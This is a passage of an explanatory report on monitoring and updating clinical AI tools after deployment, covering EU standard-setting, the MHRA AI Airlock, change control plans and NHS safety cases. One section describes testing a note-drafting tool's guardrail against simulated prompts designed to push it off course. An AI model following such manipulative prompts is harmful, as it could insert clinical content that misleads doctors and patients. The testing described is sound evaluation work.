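CEN and CENELEC respond that they remain committed to inclusive standards. The Commission argues that the work needs technical expertise, and that companies reasonably play a central part because they are the main users of the standards. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the Commission, the European Parliament and EU governments can object to a finished standard. The Commission also defends keeping working documents confidential, arguing that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

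People have a right to comment on draft standards, but using it takes work. The draft risk standard runs to 71 pages, and the Finnish standards body (SFS, 2026) and its German counterpart (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026) each gave people two months to comment. A manufacturer can assign an employee to the task, but a kidney patient worried about tap water would have to know that the draft exists. By the time the comment period opens, the committee has also settled most of the draft's structure.

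CEN could better answer the second premise by pointing out that the draft sets no acceptable level of risk and so does not determine how many injuries to allow. But the draft still determines who sets that level, and it gives that power to the company that sells the system. Its definitions mention consulting the people a system might affect, and they allow charities or advocacy groups to speak for those people. A note calls such consultation "useful" when a company defines its criteria, though the draft could have required it by using "shall".

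Outsiders can't currently check either side's claim about who dominates, because the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who else attended or whom they work for. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, addresses this problem. More openness would show who wrote the rules, but the hospital's patients would still have no say in North's limit of 1 in 10,000 unless the hospital asked to see the limit and showed it to them.

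## Keeping the specification valid after deployment

A risk limit in a contract holds only for the model, wards and working habits that the parties had in mind when they signed. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the hospital's requirement R follows from the specification S, which describes the model, together with the assumptions E, which describe the hospital. Either description may become inaccurate after deployment, so patients can lose their protection without anyone breaking the contract.

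### What changes after everyone has signed

A drafting model's output changes when the supplier replaces the model or the developer edits the prompt, the standing instructions sent with each chart. Suppose the developer rewords the prompt to make discharge letters shorter. Most family doctors prefer the new letters, but the model now omits the line about stopped medicines from some of the longest letters.

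The setting can also change while the model stays the same. The hospital might install a new records system that lists stopped medicines on a separate screen, whose contents the model never receives. The water utility might draw on a second reservoir in a dry summer, and that water might need more chlorine than equally cloudy river water.

Finally, MHRA concluded from the second phase of its AI Airlock that human review may not work as a fixed safeguard, because people tend to check output less closely when it is consistently accurate. In the earlier calculation, harm tripled when the doctors who sign the letters missed 3 in 4 gaps instead of 1 in 4.

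Hospitals can record how long doctors spend on each draft, but a fall in the typical time from 90 seconds to 20 could mean either that doctors are skimming or that the drafts need fewer corrections. A better test is to plant gaps in practice drafts that never reach a patient. If doctors find 30 of 40 planted gaps in January and 10 of 40 in June, the specification's assumption about how well they check drafts no longer holds.

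### Seven products in the AI Airlock

The Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. MHRA received 51 applications and chose seven products to study three problems: where a product's intended purpose ends, how to evaluate AI that analyses patient samples, and how to monitor and update AI after release.

MHRA helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, but the developers ran all the tests and analysed all the results. Each had a commercial or institutional interest in the outcome. MHRA's *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in the health service, where many local evaluations are weak and incentives to overclaim are often strong. The Airlock results are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for judging how good a product is.

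TORTUS, the system that drafts notes from consultations, had the most data from real use. Its developer, TORTUS AI, wanted to know how often a note might go beyond documentation and influence a clinical decision. According to MHRA's collection of case studies, the company divided each note into short passages and looked for any that the consultation didn't support. A language model then judged whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. One such passage was enough to flag the whole note. In one example, a note stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, which could lead a doctor to overlook a work-related lung disease.

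TORTUS has two safeguards. The Shell removes or rewrites unsupported passages. The Context Guardrail screens any extra text the doctor types in and is meant to stop instructions such as a request for a diagnosis. The company tested both on simulated consultations and, in the background, on 580 real ones.

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes flagged | Real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
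| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell clearly helped in both settings. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation but had no significant effect in real use. With the guardrail alone, the share of real notes flagged fell from 39 to 30 per cent, but the average share of passages flagged per note fell only from 2.9 to 2.8 per cent.

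The two settings differed because the guardrail had little to stop in real consultations. In the simulation, testers added a prompt to every consultation, and many of these prompts were designed to push the system off course. Real doctors typed in extra text in only about 15 per cent of consultations and rarely tried to misuse the system. We can therefore infer little from the simulation about how much the guardrail improves ordinary notes, or from the real consultations about whether it would stop a deliberate attack.

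The model that judged the passages counted anything that could plausibly affect a decision, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't mean that one note in five was dangerous. For example, the model flagged standard advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, because the doctor hadn't given that advice.

TORTUS AI argues that such content can move a documentation tool towards a higher-risk class of medical device. The MHRA instead treats hallucinations and omissions as safety risks to control, and says that a product's purpose may have expanded when the developer deliberately designs it to support clinical decisions. The hospital can avoid this dispute by requiring the draft to contain only what the consultation supports. An invented line of advice breaks that rule under either view.

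The problem of stability came up with Octopath, the program that counts dividing cells. Workshop participants discussed a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of about 91 per cent that varied noticeably from week to week, apparently because the mix of patients had changed. An average can hide a bad week. Suppose a laboratory checks the model against 100 confirmed dividing cells each week, and it finds 97, 96, 95 and then 76. Its sensitivity over the month is 91 per cent, which is above a minimum of 90 per cent, although it missed almost a quarter of the cells in the last week.

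Some weekly variation is due to chance. If the laboratory had only 20 confirmed cells a week, a stable model with a true sensitivity of 91 per cent would usually score between 80 and 100 per cent. A limit on weekly variation therefore needs a minimum number of cases, or the laboratory will keep investigating weeks in which nothing went wrong.

### A detectable change and a dangerous one

The MHRA found in all three areas of the Airlock that statistical significance differs from clinical importance. A change is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, but its clinical importance depends on how it affects patients.

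Suppose the developer updates the discharge-summary model, and a program compares the ward names in 100,000 drafts from each version with the patients' charts. The old version got 1,000 wrong and the new one 1,100. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 3 times in 100, so the usual significance test flags the update. But the update adds only one wrong ward name per 1,000 letters, which harms almost nobody.

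Suppose clinicians read 200 drafts from each version to look for ones that omit instructions about stopped blood thinners. They find 1 from the old version and 4 from the new one. If both versions had the same error rate, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time, so the test doesn't flag the update. But if the observed rates are accurate, a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year will go from 100 dangerous drafts a year to 400.

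The parties can avoid both mistakes by agreeing on the largest increase they would tolerate and requiring the developer to show that the true increase is smaller. If the limit is half a percentage point for each error, the update passes on wrong ward names, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.01 to 0.19 points. For missing instructions, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.7 points, which includes increases far above the limit, so the update fails on that error until the developer provides more evidence.

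This rule takes a lot of work to apply to rare errors. Even if the update hadn't changed the rate of missing instructions, clinicians would have to read about 3,100 drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of showing this. Checking that many drafts takes little work when a program can do it, as it can for medicines that the chart lists as stopped.

### A change control plan, part by part

A change control plan lets the parties decide which updates they will allow, and on what evidence, before the developer has a new version it wants to release. NHS England wrote one for Safe Summarisation, a tool that closely resembles the invented discharge-summary model. The tool extracts quotations from a patient's hospital notes and turns them into a four-section summary. A clinician then accepts, edits or rewrites each section. NHS England tested the plan on synthetic notes, so the results don't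 show how the plan would work on a ward.

The plan starts with the **types of change** it permits and the **triggers** for each. In simplified form, they include:

| Type of change | Example | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Replace Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The supplier reduces support, a fault appears or a better model becomes available |
| Prompt | Change the terminology or strengthen a safety instruction | User feedback or a newly identified risk |
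| Reference material | Add information about a new disease | The quality of the summaries falls |
| Monitoring | Change what the team measures | Clinicians seem to rely too heavily on the drafts |

A trigger works only if someone can detect it. To test this, NHS England introduced an invented disease halfway through four weeks of notes. The quality scores for the model's summaries didn't change. The model could often infer what the disease was from the surrounding symptoms, and the second model, which scored the summaries, had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details from the notes. A hospital that relied on those scores might first learn of the problem from a doctor.

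The evidence for replacing the model begins with a comparison of the two versions. NHS England noted, for example, that the newer model refuses fewer requests. Because the older model might have refused to quote passages about self-harm or overdose, the team recommended extra tests on notes with such passages and a clinical review of anything that only the newer model extracted. The team then ran both models on two weeks of notes and compared their scores.

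Under the thresholds, no score could get significantly worse, and completeness and groundedness (whether a summary keeps to its sources) were expected to improve significantly. In the test, completeness and conciseness improved, readability got worse and groundedness showed no significant change, so on a literal reading the update missed both criteria.

Neither miss is necessarily serious. The newer model seems to have put more information into each summary, and groundedness may have had no room to improve, since it stayed at the maximum when the team ran one set of notes 500 times. But the plan should specify in advance how much readability the hospital will give up for completeness, so that the developer can't decide after seeing which score fell. A small test can also pass a dangerous update under a rule against any "significantly worse" score, as described above.

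The completeness score also varied widely across the 500 runs, even though the notes were the same, and nobody had yet calibrated the model that assigned the scores. NHS England therefore turned to a method in which clinicians chose 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and a program scores how closely the answers match. A score above 0.7 indicates strong agreement, and a person reviews any score below 0.4. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the score is 0.

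These limits need to apply to each question. Suppose a summary scores 0.9 on 48 questions and 0 on the one about stopped medicines. Its average is 0.88, which looks excellent, but the 0 sends the summary to a clinician.

For sign-off, the plan requires a light clinical review that finds no safety concern and an ISO 14971 assessment that finds no increase in risk. The hypothetical hospital's contract should also name who can refuse an update. The hospital's clinician knows which wards depend on the changed section, although the developer's clinician knows the product better.

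The last part is **rollback**, which means returning to an earlier version or to summaries that people write. NHS England distinguishes local from national suspension by whether the problem affects only some users or the whole system. Rollback can fail if the supplier has already retired the old model. The hospital then needs doctors with time to write the summaries, and it may have given that time to other work.

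A series of permitted changes can also add up to a change that nobody would have permitted. If each update is allowed to lower the share of stopped medicines mentioned in the drafts by half a percentage point, ten updates can take it from 98 per cent to 93. NHS England lists cumulative change among the gaps in current guidance. One remedy is to compare every new version with both its predecessor and the version the hospital originally approved.

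### The American version

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses predetermined change control plans for devices. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. The law firm Knobbe Martens dates the current guidance to 18 August 2025 and notes that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable.

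Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use change control plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". Low use doesn't show that the plans fail, since some manufacturers may not intend to update their products.

Britain had no formal provisions for change control plans during the Airlock tests. A draft law has since introduced some, but they cover only devices that an independent certification body has to approve. NHS England intends to register Safe Summarisation in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves. Its plan would therefore fall outside the new provisions and need no outside approval. NHS England could update the tool quickly, but hospitals would have to judge for themselves whether its thresholds were strict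 enough.

The American system leaves a different gap because the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the plan without the hospital. The hospital could therefore receive an authorised update that violates an assumption in its own specification, so it should ask for the plan before it buys the product.

### Two NHS standards, two safety cases

In England, two standards divide responsibility for the clinical safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 applies to the one that uses it. Both organisations must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case and review the risks when the software changes. A hospital starts from the developer's safety case and adds the hazards from its own staff, wards and computer systems.

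This is the division in the 2018 editions, and a contract should name the edition it relies on. For the discharge-summary model, the work might divide as follows:

| Change | Developer, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Reassess the hazards, update the safety case and tell the hospital | Decide whether the new version is safe on its own wards |
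| A records system that hides stopped medicines | State in advance which information the model needs | Reassess the risk before the switch and tell the developer |
| Doctors who skim the drafts | State how much the safety case relies on their checking | Measure how many gaps they miss, and change training or workload |

The last row is the easiest to neglect. The developer can list "a doctor reviews every draft" as a safeguard, and the hospital can copy it into its hazard log. Both then rely on a check whose effectiveness nobody has measured. The specification should state the detection rate assumed in the safety case, such as a doctor finding 3 of every 4 gaps, and say who will test it and how often.

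Participants in the Octopath workshop discussed a similar problem, which arises when a hospital changes the stains it uses on tissue slides. The developers proposed a protocol for hospitals to check their scanners and stains. The participants did not settle whether the developer would still be responsible for poor results if a hospital had the protocol but didn't follow it.

### What the National Commission recommended

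On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations for a new regulatory framework. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents to the commission's earlier call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

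The Commission wants regulators to rely less on a single assessment before release. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) lists continuous monitoring in real use among its main proposals. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* summarises several of the 44 recommendations, including these:

- Recommendation 6 would introduce change control plans, with limits on what they can cover.
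- Recommendation 18 calls for clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information about performance and safety.
- Recommendation 28 asks for contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, including responsibility for the required risk controls.
- Recommendation 33 would have healthcare providers train their staff to use AI.

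The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). This did not change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the response sets ten priorities for the next year, including stronger assurance after a product goes on sale, and leaves the detail of many reforms for later. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that MHRA also opened applications for the Airlock's third phase, which will test themes from the Commission's report.

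Recommendation 28 is probably the most immediately useful to the hospital and its developer, because they can follow it without waiting for legislation. Their contract could require the developer to give 30 days' notice of an update and the hospital to report every missing instruction within a week, and it could allow either side to suspend the model.

### Who pays for monitoring

Mondaq's summary says the proposals would place a greater burden on both providers and adopters of AI, who would have to collect performance data and respond to it. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that developers will have to invest in monitoring systems and governance.

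Checking a new version can cost much more than a safeguard. If a clinician costs £60 an hour and needs ten minutes to check a draft, checking 3,100 drafts costs £31,000. The program that compares drafts with the chart cost £5,000 a year in the earlier example. A small developer might respond by updating its model less often, which would leave known faults in place for longer.

The trade association techUK has proposed a fast track for low-risk products and a fuller process for the rest. That would save money, but a product's risk class may be a poor guide to how much monitoring it needs. Safe Summarisation would be in the lowest class, yet a tool that summarises hospital notes can omit the fact that a patient's blood thinner was stopped.

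Hospitals can also save money by sharing tests. If 100 hospitals each tested the same update, they would spend £3.1 million in total, while a single shared test would cost £31,000. Health Innovation Network's *Aligning vision and reality* calls for national platforms that test algorithms independently, so developers would also no longer have to test their own. But a national test can't detect that one hospital's new records system hides stopped medicines, or that doctors on one ward have started to skim.

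Who pays for monitoring also affects what people find. A developer that pays for it has a reason to look less hard for faults. If each hospital pays, the poorest will probably monitor least, even though their doctors may be the most rushed. One reasonable division is for the developer to fund an independent test of each update, since it chooses when to release one, and for each hospital to pay for measuring how its own doctors check the model's drafts. The hospital should include that cost when it decides whether to buy the model, because some of the hour a day that each doctor saves will go into checking that the drafts are still safe.
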